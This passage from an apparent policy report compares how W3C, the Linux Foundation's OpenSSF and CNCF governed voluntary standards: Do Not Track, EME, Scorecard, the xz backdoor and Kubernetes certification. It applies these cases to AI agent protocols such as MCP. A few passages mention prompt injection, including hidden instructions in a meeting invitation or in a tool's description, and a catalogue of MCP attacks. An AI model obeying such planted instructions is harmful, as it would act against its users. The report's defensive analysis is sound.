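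The alliance then offered a compromise. According to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), it would have limited companies' ability to keep the addresses of specific pages a person had visited. They could still have kept conclusions drawn from those visits, such as that the person was "interested in travel". The group rejected the proposal on 16 July 2013, after eight face-to-face meetings and thousands of emails. The co-chairs explained their reasons in about 40 pages.

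People on both sides then quit. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy advocate, resigned that summer. MediaPost's *Digital Ad Alliance No Longer Aligned, Pulls Out Of Web Privacy Initiative* (2013) reported that Swire left to join a task force on surveillance by the National Security Agency. The alliance withdrew on 17 September, complaining that the group still hadn't defined tracking or the harm it wanted to prevent. CDD's *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3* put much of the blame on the alliance, and on Google and Yahoo in particular.

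Mayer and the alliance wanted very different standards, but both complained that the chairs had no settled rules for making decisions. Swire replied that people who lose an argument on substance often blame the procedure. He had a stake in defending the process, but his diagnosis is persuasive because better voting rules, though they might have produced a winner, couldn't have made the losers adopt the standard.

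#### What the finished text required

W3C continued its work on Do Not Track, and its chief executive at the time, Jeff Jaffe, promised "renewed momentum", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*. The specification for the Do Not Track signal became a Candidate Recommendation in August 2015, and the rules for websites followed in April 2016. The table summarises the final version of those rules, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019).

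| Who receives "DNT: 1" | What it may do |
|---|---|
| The website the user chose to visit | Collect data about the visit and use it, including for its own advertising, but not pass it to outside companies that the rules bar from collecting it |
| An outside company with content on the page | Track the user across sites only with consent, apart from limited uses of data for billing, security, debugging and capping how often an advertisement appears |
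| Any company that disregards the signal | Continue, but it must tell the browser and explain its reasons in its privacy policy |

Under these rules, a company with a popular website could still have learned a lot about its visitors, but an advertising network that depended on other people's pages would have lost most of its data. In *‘Do Not Track’*, an advertising-industry column, Chapell argued that the proposal would be great for Google and Facebook. Privacy advocates who wanted strict rules and small advertising companies that wanted lenient ones therefore both had reasons to dislike the result.

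#### Why websites ignored it

By June 2018 all the major browsers could send the Do Not Track signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). But websites had little reason to act on it. Ignoring the signal didn't break a page, as ignoring a compatibility standard can, and the browser couldn't detect what the site did with its records afterwards.

Browsers could have blocked advertisers that disregarded the signal, just as they can stop trusting a company that issues faulty website certificates, but the standard didn't call for this. In 2017 Apple's Safari began restricting tracking cookies directly, which didn't require advertisers to cooperate.

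In 2013 California required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but let them ignore it. European regulators told the group in 2015 that a signal limited to outside companies wouldn't be enough to comply with EU law. According to *What Rules the Internet*, the group didn't adopt most of their recommendations. A website could therefore honour the signal and still break European law, which removed one of the best commercial reasons to adopt it. W3C extended the group's charter in 2017 and 2018, partly in the hope that the signal could be used to manage consent under the EU's new privacy law.

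Jia (2019) announced the group's closure on 17 January 2019, giving the reason that "adoption has not proceeded". W3C published both texts as Notes, which don't carry its members' endorsement. Participants didn't fully agree on who was responsible. In an email exchange involving Seltzer, W3C's strategy lead, someone suggested changing the reason in a draft of the closing statement from a shortage of W3C members willing to implement the standard to a shortage of websites.

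Users gained nothing when W3C refused to endorse a standard that hardly anyone used, though the refusal could be seen as the process working properly. Some of the advertising alliance's critics shared its doubts about W3C's role. Digital News Asia's opinion article *Web Consortium's failures show limits of self-regulation* argued that bodies like W3C can't legitimately settle questions of public policy.

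Agents would face the same problem with any instruction that depends on the recipient's good faith. Suppose a user's assistant told a booking agent, through A2A, not to keep her travel plans. Because A2A hides the booking agent's memory, the assistant couldn't tell whether the agent had complied, even if "keep" were clearly defined.

### Encrypted Media Extensions

W3C's other dispute was over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard that large companies badly wanted. EME lets a browser play copy-protected video without a separate plug-in. When a user starts a film, the web page connects to a decryption module in the browser. The module produces a request for a key, which the page forwards to the film service's server. The module then uses the reply to unlock the video. EME standardises the messages between the page and the module, but leaves the module's design to its maker. Most modules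 are secret, proprietary software.

The Hollywood studios' trade association, which had recently joined W3C, insisted on copy protection, and Netflix strongly supported it, according to Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved In Secret Vote* (2017). Engineers from Google, Microsoft and Netflix edited the specification. Mozilla disliked copy protection but added it to Firefox because it feared people would switch to a browser that could play protected films.

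The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation and W3C member, had opposed the project since 2013. It was especially worried about the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing copy protection even for many otherwise lawful purposes. Despite some narrow exceptions in the law, security researchers could be sued for taking apart a decryption module to look for flaws, while criminals would not be deterred. LWN's *EME is now a W3C recommendation* quotes a letter in which EFF called the result a "legally unauditable attack-surface" in browsers used by billions of people. EFF had similar concerns for archivists and people who adapt videos for disabled viewers.

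Other members objected too. The Ethereum Foundation (2017), which supports the Ethereum blockchain, filed a formal objection in April 2017 and argued that EME was inconsistent with W3C's mission.

#### The promise not to sue

EFF eventually offered to drop its opposition in return for a covenant, a binding promise modelled on W3C's patent policy. As EFF later described the offer, members would agree not to sue people under copy-protection law alone. A studio could still sue somebody who pirated its films, because piracy also infringes copyright, but not a researcher who merely bypassed the protection to study a flaw.

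W3C never made the covenant a condition of approval. Doctorow (2017), a writer who worked with EFF on the campaign, reported on 6 July that W3C intended to publish EME without safeguards for accessibility, security research or competition. Berners-Lee had overruled the objections. EFF appealed, arguing that W3C had never asked its members to decide on the covenant.

This was the first appeal in W3C's history, according to ePanorama's *World Wide Web Consortium abandons consensus, standardizes DRM with 58.4% support*. *EFF resigns from W3C* (2017), a mailing-list post, repeats Techdirt's figure of 185 participating members. Of these, 108 voted to publish EME, 57 voted against and 20 abstained. EME had the support of 58% of participants, or 65% of those who voted for or against. W3C published it as a Recommendation on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day.

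The result isn't a reliable measure of support for the covenant. Members voted on whether to approve Berners-Lee's decision, so a company that wanted both EME and protection for researchers could not vote for that combination. W3C also approved the standard with almost a third of the participating members opposed, even though it is built on consensus.

#### W3C's defence

W3C had a strong practical argument for approving EME. Studios wouldn't license their films without copy protection, and people wanted to watch films online. The major browsers already supported EME by the time of the vote and would have kept it whatever W3C decided. Berners-Lee pointed out before the decision that W3C had no power to forbid it.

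The alternatives to EME could also have been worse for users. Websites had previously relied on plug-ins such as Flash, which had a long history of security flaws. Film services could also have moved to their own apps, which may have wider access to a person's device. In MacSurfer's *EFF resigns from W3C in wake of EME DRM standardisation*, Berners-Lee argues that encrypted video is safer in a browser because the browser protects security and privacy. Taking on the work let W3C write some of those protections into the standard, such as requiring pages to use a secure connection and letting users clear identifiers that could reveal who they are. If W3C had declined the work, the same companies could have written the interface without W3C's reviews.

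This is a good reason for W3C to have worked on EME, but a weaker reason to have approved it without the covenant. As EFF pointed out, the project benefited from W3C's patent commitments, staff and moral authority. If the companies valued these, W3C could have asked for something in return. Nobody knows how many companies would have signed the covenant, because W3C didn't ask them.

W3C's bargaining position was probably not very strong, though. The companies had already shipped EME, and another standards body could have published it. A rival group of browser makers had been developing HTML, the language of web pages, since 2004. If W3C had insisted on the covenant, the studios might have left, and researchers would have been no safer.

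The contrast with patents suggests that companies will bind themselves when they get something in return. A company that gives up its patent claims gets the same concession from its competitors. The covenant would have required studios and software makers to give up legal claims, while most of the benefit went to researchers and the public. The eight agent companies in the earlier example faced the same obstacle, but such promises are still possible. AAIF could ask its members not to sue researchers who test agents and MCP servers in good faith, and companies that sell security products might welcome it. AAIF would have the most influence before its members shipped the products they wanted to protect.

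W3C has since begun work on a narrower security problem, how to report and handle suspected vulnerabilities in its own standards. Its Security Interest Group published a draft policy on 30 June 2026, according to CADE Project's *W3C publishes draft policy for reporting security vulnerabilities in standards*. The draft does not cover flaws in companies' decryption modules, so researchers who find them would still need protection from legal action by those companies.

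### W3C's agent groups

W3C now hosts work on protocols for AI agents, although it hasn't adopted any of them as a standard. Its *AI Agent Protocol Community Group* is developing ways for agents to find one another, prove their identities and work together across the web. This work overlaps considerably with A2A. The group plans to include authentication and authorisation, as well as end-to-end encryption so that companies relaying messages between two agents can't read them.

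The group published the first draft of a white paper in May 2025. It published the first draft of a protocol that August (W3C, 2025) and has scheduled online meetings every two weeks until June 2027. Gaowei Chang, one of the group's two chairs, also started a separate open-source project, the Agent Network Protocol (Chang, *Exploring Collaboration Between AI Agent Protocol CG and WebAgents CG*). The group's white paper is about that protocol. Chang had presented the project to W3C's WebAgents Community Group before the new group began.

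A community group has much less authority than a working group. According to W3C's *Proposed Group*, this one needed only five supporters to start. It can publish a document and call it a specification without a vote of W3C's members. To become a Recommendation, the protocol would have to move to a working group with an approved charter and then go through wide review, developer testing and member review. A company that calls the current draft a "W3C standard" is therefore misleading its customers.

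The patent protection is also narrower. Under W3C's contributor agreement for community groups, people who don't join a later working group must license only the patents that cover their own contributions to the finished standard. Working group members generally have to license every patent they own that is essential to the standard, including for parts that somebody else wrote. In January 2026 W3C's patent specialists considered whether to change the terms to help other organisations develop community drafts, and recommended no change, according to Jacobs (2026).

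The right to object formally is also part of W3C's main process, and community groups have separate rules. If the hospital engineer found that the draft protocol let an agent leak patient records, the engineer could raise the problem with the group and try to persuade its members to fix it. The engineer could not file a formal objection, with a Council and a published ruling, until W3C proposed a working group to take over the protocol.

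## How the Linux Foundation took on open-source security

The Linux Foundation has tried to make open-source software more secure mainly by raising money from companies and giving maintainers free tools. It began this work after a serious flaw was discovered in 2014, and now does much of it through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OpenSSF can't make anyone use its checklists, automated scores and signing tools, although some of its sister foundations require a few of them. Researchers have found signs that projects with higher scores leave fewer known flaws unfixed, but haven't shown that these projects have fewer flaws to begin with.

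### Heartbleed and the first fund

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts much of the traffic between browsers and websites. It includes a "heartbeat", a short message that one computer sends to check that the other is still connected. The message contains some text and a number giving the text's length, and the other computer sends the same text back. A version of OpenSSL released in 2012 didn't check that the number matched the text. An attacker could send one letter, claim it was 64,000 letters long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the private key a website uses to prove its identity.

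The flaw, known as Heartbleed, became public on 7 April 2014. It had been in OpenSSL's public code for two years, where anyone could have found it, but hardly anyone had the job of reading that code. OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. eWEEK listed the lack of money as one of many potential causes.

On 24 April the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for neglected projects. Thirteen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in all. "We should have done this three years ago to be honest," Jim Zemlin, the foundation's executive director, told Ars Technica. Five more companies joined in May, bringing the total to $5.4 million.

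A steering committee of the companies that paid chose which projects to support, with advice from outside experts such as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. The Linux Foundation (2014) announced funding for two full-time OpenSSL developers and for a separate group to audit OpenSSL's code. The first round also included OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in step. In June 2015 the Linux Foundation (2015) announced nearly $500,000 for three more projects.

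Zemlin wanted the fund to replace "reactive, crisis-driven responses" with regular reviews of what important projects needed. But the companies gave voluntarily and could stop once Heartbleed was out of the news.

### Log4Shell and the $150 million plan

In August 2020 the Linux Foundation combined this work with a security coalition led by GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, to form OpenSSF. By October 2021 OpenSSF had $10 million in new commitments, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation Raises $10 Million in New Commitments* (2021). Its largest funders, the Premier members, included Amazon, Cisco, Google, IBM and JPMorgan Chase.

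Two months later, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free library that programs use to record their activity. If a record contained a certain kind of text, Log4j treated the text as an instruction and could fetch and run code from an attacker's computer. Sometimes the attacker only had to type the text into a search box or a chat window. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, closely resembles the trick in which a stranger hides an instruction for an agent in a meeting invitation. Log4j already had a neutral owner, the charitable Apache Software Foundation, but volunteers maintained it.

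The White House held a meeting on open-source security in January 2022. At a second meeting on 12 May, the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF presented a ten-point plan to officials and more than 90 executives from 37 companies, according to OpenSSF's *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released* (2022). The plan included training, audits and safer ways to build and distribute software. It would cost more than $150 million over two years, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged just over $30 million, about a fifth of that. MeriTalk reported that the organisers would identify more funding as the plan evolved.

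Later spending is easiest to trace through Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund that pays for security work in important projects. By March 2026 it had made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million. These grants don't directly measure how much of the plan was carried out, because Alpha-Omega started a few months before the May meeting and companies also contributed staff. Google, for instance, formed an "Open Source Maintenance Crew" of its own engineers, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Software Security*. The plan proposed auditing up to 200 critical components a year, whereas Alpha-Omega completed just over 60 audits and other engagements in 2025.

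### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test computer took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz Utils, a free compression tool that most versions of Linux include. Somebody had hidden a backdoor in it that let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected computers without logging in. Freund published his findings on 29 March. By then the altered versions had reached test releases of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable releases that most servers run.

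The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent more than two years preparing. Jia Tan began sending useful contributions in late 2021, when Lasse Collin maintained xz alone. The next year, several accounts, probably part of the scheme, complained that Collin was working too slowly and pressed him to share control. Collin answered that he had struggled with his mental health and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. He eventually made Jia Tan a co-maintainer.

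OpenSSF had no authority over xz, which wasn't a Linux Foundation project, and its tools didn't uncover the plot. The organisations that controlled something users depended on could act quickly. Debian and Fedora returned to older versions of xz, and GitHub suspended the project's repository. OpenSSF could warn people, and in April it published an alert with the OpenJS Foundation, a sister body for JavaScript projects. OpenJS had received suspicious emails from strangers asking to become maintainers of a popular project.

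Nobody knows how often such attempts succeed, because the successful ones stay hidden. The xz attack is good evidence that a project maintained by a single tired volunteer is an attractive target. It also complicates the usual remedy of finding help for that volunteer, because the attacker, Jia Tan, had joined the project as a helper.

### How each tool works

| Tool | What it provides | Who does the checking |
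|---|---|---|
| Best Practices Badge | A mark for projects that follow a list of practices | The project itself, with some automated checks |
| Scorecard | A score from 0 to 10 | A program that inspects the project's public repository |
| Security Baseline | A shorter checklist of security requirements | Usually the project itself |
| Sigstore | A signature showing who published a file | The user's software or a package registry |
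| SLSA | A record of how and from what source a file was built | The build service creates it and the user verifies it |

To earn a badge, a maintainer answers a long questionnaire on OpenSSF's website. The badge has three levels: passing, silver and gold. OpenSSF's *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (All Levels)* requires a project at the passing level, for example, to answer any vulnerability report within 14 days and to have a main developer who knows how to design secure software. The website fills in some answers automatically and rejects obviously wrong ones, but it can't test what a developer knows.

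By May 2026 more than 10,000 projects had entered the badge programme, and about 10% of those pursuing the badge had reached the passing level. OpenSSF presents this as proof of rigour, but it could equally mean that many maintainers register and then run out of time. The sister foundation LF Energy warns its projects that the roughly 65 criteria take weeks to complete properly.

To earn a silver badge, a project must be able to continue within a week of losing any one person. The rule makes sense for a project like xz, but Collin would have met much of it by giving Jia Tan access.

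#### One Scorecard result

Scorecard runs without the maintainer's help. According to OpenSSF, the program scores a series of checks from 0 to 10, then takes a weighted average. Checks for critical risks have a weight of 10, high risks 7.5, medium risks 5 and low risks 2.5. The table works through six of the checks for an imaginary calendar server that connects to assistants through MCP.

| Check | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
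|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders hijack the automated build? | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Do people review changes to the code? | 4 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Are there known, unfixed vulnerabilities? | 8 | 7.5 | 60 |
| Does the project use fuzzing (testing with large numbers of random inputs)? | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Does it explain how to report a vulnerability? | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Does it have a licence? | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Total | | 37.5 | 265 |

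The server's score is 265 ÷ 37.5, or 7.1. If the maintainer sets up a fuzzing tool, the score rises to 8.4, even if the tool never finds a bug. If she instead gets every change reviewed, which is far more work, the score rises only to 8.3. A maintainer who wants a better score therefore has a reason to start with the tools. None of the checks tests whether the server deletes appointments without asking.

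#### Baseline, Sigstore and SLSA

The Security Baseline, released in February 2025, is the checklist most relevant to a foundation that wants a minimum standard. Wheeler (2026), in *Getting an OpenSSF Baseline Badge with the Best Practices Badge System*, describes a three-level list whose requirements depend on a project's maturity. Even the lowest level requires people who can change the code to log in with more than a password. Projects can now fill in the Baseline on the badge website and display a badge for it. The August 2026 version of OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026) also maps its requirements to outside frameworks, so that work on the Baseline can also be used for those frameworks.

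Sigstore replaces the long-lived secret keys that developers used to guard, and sometimes lost, with temporary ones. A developer logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a temporary key and expires after about ten minutes. The developer signs the file with this key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. Anyone who downloads the file can check which account signed it.

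SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, covers how software was built before it was signed. At the first level, the build process produces a record of the source code it used. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At the third, the service isolates each build so that the record is very hard to forge, even for the project's own developers.

Signatures alone wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, who was entitled to sign releases of xz. SLSA could have made the attack harder. Jia Tan put a crucial script in the downloadable package but left it out of the public repository, where other developers might have seen it. A build service that worked only from the repository would have omitted the script. Jia Tan could still have added it to the repository and hoped nobody noticed.

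The hospital engineer could use much of this technology for signed tool lists. But a dishonest supplier can still sign a misleading tool description.

### Do higher scores go with fewer flaws?

It is hard to tell whether these practices make software safer, because nobody knows how many flaws a program has. Researchers can count only the flaws that someone has found and reported, and people look hardest at popular, well-run software.

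In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) compared Scorecard results with reported vulnerabilities in JavaScript and Python packages. Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities. The practices that best predicted the number of reported vulnerabilities were active maintenance, code review, protection of the main copy of the code, and having a security policy. But models based on Scorecard's practices explained only about a tenth of the variation in that number between packages.

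Veracode's *Quantifying the Probability of Flaws in Open Source* similarly found that projects with a security policy, fuzzing or code review had more known flaws. Veracode, which sells security testing, explains that a security policy tells people how to report a vulnerability, so a project that has one will probably receive more reports. Of the practices, lacking a tool to keep a project's components up to date was most strongly linked to unfixed flaws.

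Measuring repairs avoids part of the problem. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (2025) compared Scorecard results for JavaScript projects with the number of vulnerabilities still open and the time projects took to fix vulnerable components. Projects with higher scores had fewer open vulnerabilities and made repairs faster. This is consistent with the earlier findings because maintainers of careful projects learn about more flaws and also fix them, so these projects have more known vulnerabilities in total but fewer still open.

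OpenSSF has been more confident than this evidence justifies. In 2022 it publicised work by Sonatype, another security vendor, under the headline *Report Finds OpenSSF Scorecards Are Highly Effective Measures to Assess Project Security*. Sonatype had trained a model to tell from Scorecard checks which projects had known vulnerabilities. That may help a company choose between two libraries, but it doesn't show that raising a project's score will make it safer, since neglect could cause both the low score and the vulnerabilities.

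The best way to find out would be to help some randomly chosen projects with these practices and compare them with the rest. Until someone does that, a high score for an MCP server is decent evidence that its maintainers will fix flaws they hear about, but poor evidence that the server has none.

### When a voluntary badge becomes a condition

OpenSSF describes the badge as a way for projects to certify themselves voluntarily, but another foundation can require it for a status that projects want. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, a project must earn the passing badge and have an outside firm review its security to graduate, the top stage at CNCF. The outside review matters more because someone other than the maintainers examines the software. The project must then plan how to deal with both the serious findings and the less serious ones.

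CNCF describes the conditions as expectations for projects that want its benefits, such as its support and good name. It can't stop anyone from publishing insecure software, but it can refuse to grant that software graduated status. This gives it some power over projects that are still seeking graduation, but less over those that have already graduated.

Film-industry projects also earn the badge as they progress through the Academy Software Foundation, according to its *OpenSSF Best Practices Badge FAQ*. LF AI & Data asks projects at its top stage for the gold badge, and LF Energy tells new projects to start working on the passing badge immediately.

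LF Decentralized Trust, which hosts blockchain software and grew out of a project called Hyperledger, took a looser approach. A task force there first drafted strict conditions based on Scorecard, including scores of 10 out of 10 for code review and for limiting what a project's automated tools could change. Hyperledger's *Project Lifecycle Transitions based on OpenSSF Scorecard* (2024) records that the task force chose weaker rules in August 2024. Maintainers must report their projects' scores each year, but the criteria are "strictly" a guideline, and the technical committee uses its discretion when promoting or demoting projects. The task force also decided against creating its own badges, partly because of the extra work for maintainers.

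Discretion has advantages over a fixed threshold. A small project may score low for reasons that have little to do with risk, and a threshold encourages people to chase points. But a committee of peers may find it awkward to demote a popular project when no rule requires it.

A proposal to CNCF would also require projects to meet the lowest level of the Security Baseline before joining. AAIF could adopt the same condition now, because the Baseline defines security practices and AAIF's admission rules do not.

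### Who runs OpenSSF and who pays

OpenSSF had 117 member organisations at the end of 2025. Its Premier members hold most of its governing board seats, as in AAIF, but its technical governance depends less on membership fees than AAIF's. The Technical Advisory Council, which oversees the tools, has nine members. According to OpenSSF, the community elects six and the board appoints three. In 2026 the council's members worked for IBM, Google, GitHub, Microsoft, Intel, Bloomberg, Ericsson and two small companies, Kusari and DeployHub.

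The sums are modest for software that so many companies depend on. OpenSSF (2026) reported that in 2025 the council awarded just over $660,000 to 14 initiatives, and Alpha-Omega spent $5.8 million on 14 open-source projects. Security work on critical projects that year fixed 52 vulnerabilities and set up five fuzzing systems.

Some evidence suggests that money helps. DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024), a study from the Atlantic Council think tank, found that projects with more funding tended to have better Scorecard results, as did those with more separate sources of funding. DFRLab had only moderate confidence in this finding. The study measured practices rather than flaws, and well-run projects may simply be better at attracting donors.

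In March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind, so the money came from five corporate groups. All five are also Platinum members of AAIF.

They also make the AI models that prompted the grants.

### Too many true reports

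Maintainers first complained about AI-written vulnerability reports because so many were wrong. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, stopped paying rewards for reports after a flood of worthless ones. The models then improved, a change that OpenSSF's chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, dates to that spring, as quoted in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Maintainers now had to cope with a large number of reports about real flaws.

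In May, Linus Torvalds complained that the Linux kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept finding the same bugs. By August, OpenSSL's security inbox was receiving about 70 messages a month, up from about nine. Twelve years after Heartbleed, the project needed more people to fix flaws, though it had plenty looking for them.

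The Linux Foundation's main answer is Akrites, which it announced in June 2026 with backing from companies such as Anthropic, Google, JPMorgan Chase and OpenAI. Its shared team collects reports, removes duplicates, confirms the flaws and prepares fixes. Perron (2026), who directs the team, wrote on a security mailing list that it would normally have a patch ready before contacting a project. Akrites received thousands of reports in its first two months, and Robinson estimated that 30% were duplicates. He expected the automated system to start in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (2026).

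GitHub and Microsoft tried something similar on a smaller scale. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, as Wolf and Cochran (2026) explain in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. That spared the maintainers from sorting through the other findings, but each of the 99 still needed a repair. Varun Badhwar, who runs the security company Endor Labs, said that under 5% of recently found and confirmed open-source vulnerabilities had been patched. His company sells help with this problem, so he has a reason to stress it.

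### OpenSSF's work on agents

OpenSSF treats AI mostly as a tool for writing and checking code. In November 2026 OpenSSF (2026) announced a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. It also joined MOSAIC, a group of organisations that wants consistent AI security standards and is mapping the many existing efforts. In a report it supported, 58% of the teams surveyed shipped code faster than their security reviews could handle. OpenSSF now employs a security architect for AI and agentic systems.

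OpenSSF's AI/ML Security working group oversees a project for signing AI models, so that users can detect tampering, and SAFE-Framework, which hosts a catalogue of known attacks on MCP systems and defences against them. OpenSSF classes both as "sandbox" projects, its earliest stage, while Sigstore and SLSA have graduated.

A developer could use the catalogue to learn, for instance, how a hostile server might hide instructions to a model in a tool's description. Using it is optional, and OpenSSF has no say over what MCP's core maintainers put in the specification. If OpenSSF and AAIF's security working group agreed on one list, AAIF could require it of new projects, which OpenSSF can't do. Such a list still wouldn't cover mistakes that an agent makes when no attacker is involved.

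### Tools or duties

A sceptic might see these donations as a way for companies to avoid obligations. The companies choose how much to give and can stop at any time, and the money has tended to arrive after a crisis. The Linux Foundation promised in 2014 to act before the next Heartbleed, but it was raising money again after Log4Shell and after the AI reports. A company that ships free code in a profitable product can also point to its donation when someone asks why it didn't check the code itself.

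Maintainers mostly describe a different problem, a lack of time. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* reports that constant security work takes more energy than many of them have, and sometimes knowledge they lack. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a similar warning that AI coding tools give maintainers more to review, while many projects have no reliable funding. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel maintainer, welcomed the 2026 grants but said money alone wouldn't solve the problem. He wanted help with sorting and processing security reports.

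Some of this testimony comes from interested parties. GitHub is a donor, and the Linux Foundation employs Kroah-Hartman. But Collin had nothing to gain when he described xz as an unpaid hobby, two years before the backdoor in it was discovered. A legal duty to respond within a week wouldn't have given him more time to work on it, and he might reasonably have quit.

That is a strong argument against putting duties on volunteers, but it doesn't apply to the companies that use their work, which have the engineers to carry out those duties. From December 2027, European law will put some of them on manufacturers, who must check the free components in their products. MCP is also very different from xz, since several of its core maintainers work for some of the richest companies in the industry.

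Akrites has more definite requirements for its members than earlier programmes did. Each must pay a fee and supply between one and ten engineers. The commitment binds only companies that join, but maintainers have been asking for engineers.

Akrites deliberately has little power over projects. In July, Eli Schwartz, a Gentoo Linux developer, complained of hearing that Akrites would declare itself the "maintainer of last resort" for any project that was too slow. Wheeler (2026), a Linux Foundation employee who doesn't work on Akrites, replied that this would happen only where a project had no active maintainer. Otherwise, repairs go back to each project "on maintainers' terms", as the Linux Foundation (2026) promised at the launch. MCP's maintainers could therefore decline even a thoroughly tested patch that Akrites had written for one of MCP's SDKs.

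## How voluntary technical rules have been enforced

Ignoring a voluntary technical rule can have serious consequences. A company whose product fails the Kubernetes tests can't put Kubernetes in the product's name, and a company that issues website certificates can lose most of its business when browsers stop trusting it. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) and its projects have tests, grades and a registry, but none of these would penalise the operator of an insecure MCP server very much. The companies that make popular assistants could impose a larger penalty, although some of them compete with the operators they would be penalising.

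### Certified Kubernetes

Anyone may change Kubernetes and sell the result. By October 2017 there were more than 60 platforms and distributions, according to Kubernetes (2017). The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) started a certification programme so that customers could move between them. In November Kubernetes (2017) announced the first certified products, from 32 vendors. By 2025 there were more than 100 certified products, according to CNCF's *New initiative targets cloud native AI portability and reliability across environments* (2025).

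Suppose a company called Acme wants to sell a product as "Acme Kubernetes". It runs the conformance tests itself, using a free program such as Sonobuoy, and may not skip any. Version 1.34 has 424 tests, according to *How I Contributed to the CNCF Kubernetes Conformance Program*, a developer's account of certifying another product. A full run can take an hour or more.

Acme then submits four files to a public repository: two logs of the results, a description of the product, and instructions for repeating the run. Under CNCF's procedure, automated checks confirm that the logs include every required test and show no failures, and a reviewer accepts the submission. Acme also signs a form agreeing to the programme's terms. CNCF charges Acme no fee if it is a member or a non-profit.

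Nobody at CNCF tests the product, so the programme relies on customers to catch a false result. Under CNCF's terms, Acme must let its customers run the same tests. If a customer's run fails, the Linux Foundation, which owns the trademark, can notify Acme. Acme then has 30 days to fix the problem and pass again. Otherwise, it must remove the name and logo from its website and marketing.

Certification also expires. Acme may use the name with a particular version of Kubernetes until 12 months after that version's release or nine months after the next version's, whichever is later. If one version came out on 1 January 2026 and the next on 1 May, Acme's permission for the older version would end on 1 February 2027. Acme can keep using the name by continuing to certify newer versions.

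The open licence still lets a supplier that fails the Kubernetes conformance tests sell the software, but not under the Kubernetes name. Losing the name works as a penalty because customers look for it, and because passing the tests is not much of a burden, since a product that ran ordinary Kubernetes applications badly would be hard to sell anyway.

#### How little of it is security

A certified Kubernetes product can still be badly secured. The tests cover only finished features that every version of Kubernetes must have. The Kubernetes project cites policy enforcement as an example of an optional feature that can't be included. Mirantis, which certified a product in 2026, says the tests do cover some access control. But they can't show whether a customer has given every employee administrator access.

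The terms also forbid companies from claiming that CNCF or the Linux Foundation has certified their products, or from implying that either organization endorses them.

A foundation could use the same method for security. CNCF's *Conformance Programs*, its advice to other projects, lists security requirements among the criteria a project might choose. It also recommends concentrating on compatibility and using objectively measurable criteria. Signed tool lists, the control the hospital engineer wants in MCP, would suit such a test because the tester can alter a signed list and check whether the assistant rejects it. It would be much harder to test whether a consent dialogue gives a tired doctor enough information to make a sensible choice.

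CNCF can raise its requirements after companies have joined. In November 2025 it launched a separate programme for platforms that run AI workloads. The number of certified products grew from 18 to 31 by March 2026, according to Cloud Native Now's *CNCF Nearly Doubles Certified Kubernetes AI Platforms, Adds Agentic Workflow Validation* (2026). That month CNCF (2026) announced tougher rules for version 1.35 of Kubernetes. AAIF could likewise begin with an easy test for MCP products and add security requirements later.

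AAIF would need help from the people who already control MCP to run a conformance programme. At CNCF, the governing board authorises such a programme, but the project's own developers write the criteria. If AAIF copied that arrangement, MCP's maintainers could leave signatures out of the criteria. LF Projects, which sets MCP's trademark policy, would also have to agree to the use of the MCP name.

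### How browsers police certificate issuers

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate. In this file, an outside company, called the issuer, vouches that the site's encryption key belongs to that web address. The browser accepts the certificate only if it trusts the issuer. A careless issuer endangers every website, including those that never hired it, because it could vouch for an impostor.

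Issuers and browser makers write the common rules in the CA/Browser Forum ("CA" means certificate authority, another name for an issuer). The rules cover how an issuer checks who controls a website, what a certificate must contain and how quickly the issuer must revoke a faulty one. Issuers must also submit regular audit reports to the browser makers.

Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft each keep their own list of the issuers their browsers trust and can remove an issuer without asking the forum.

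#### Symantec

The Symantec case tested whether a certificate issuer could be too big to remove. Google estimated that Symantec's certificates made up more than 30% of all valid ones in 2015. That year, Google discovered that Symantec employees had issued test certificates for Google's web addresses without permission.

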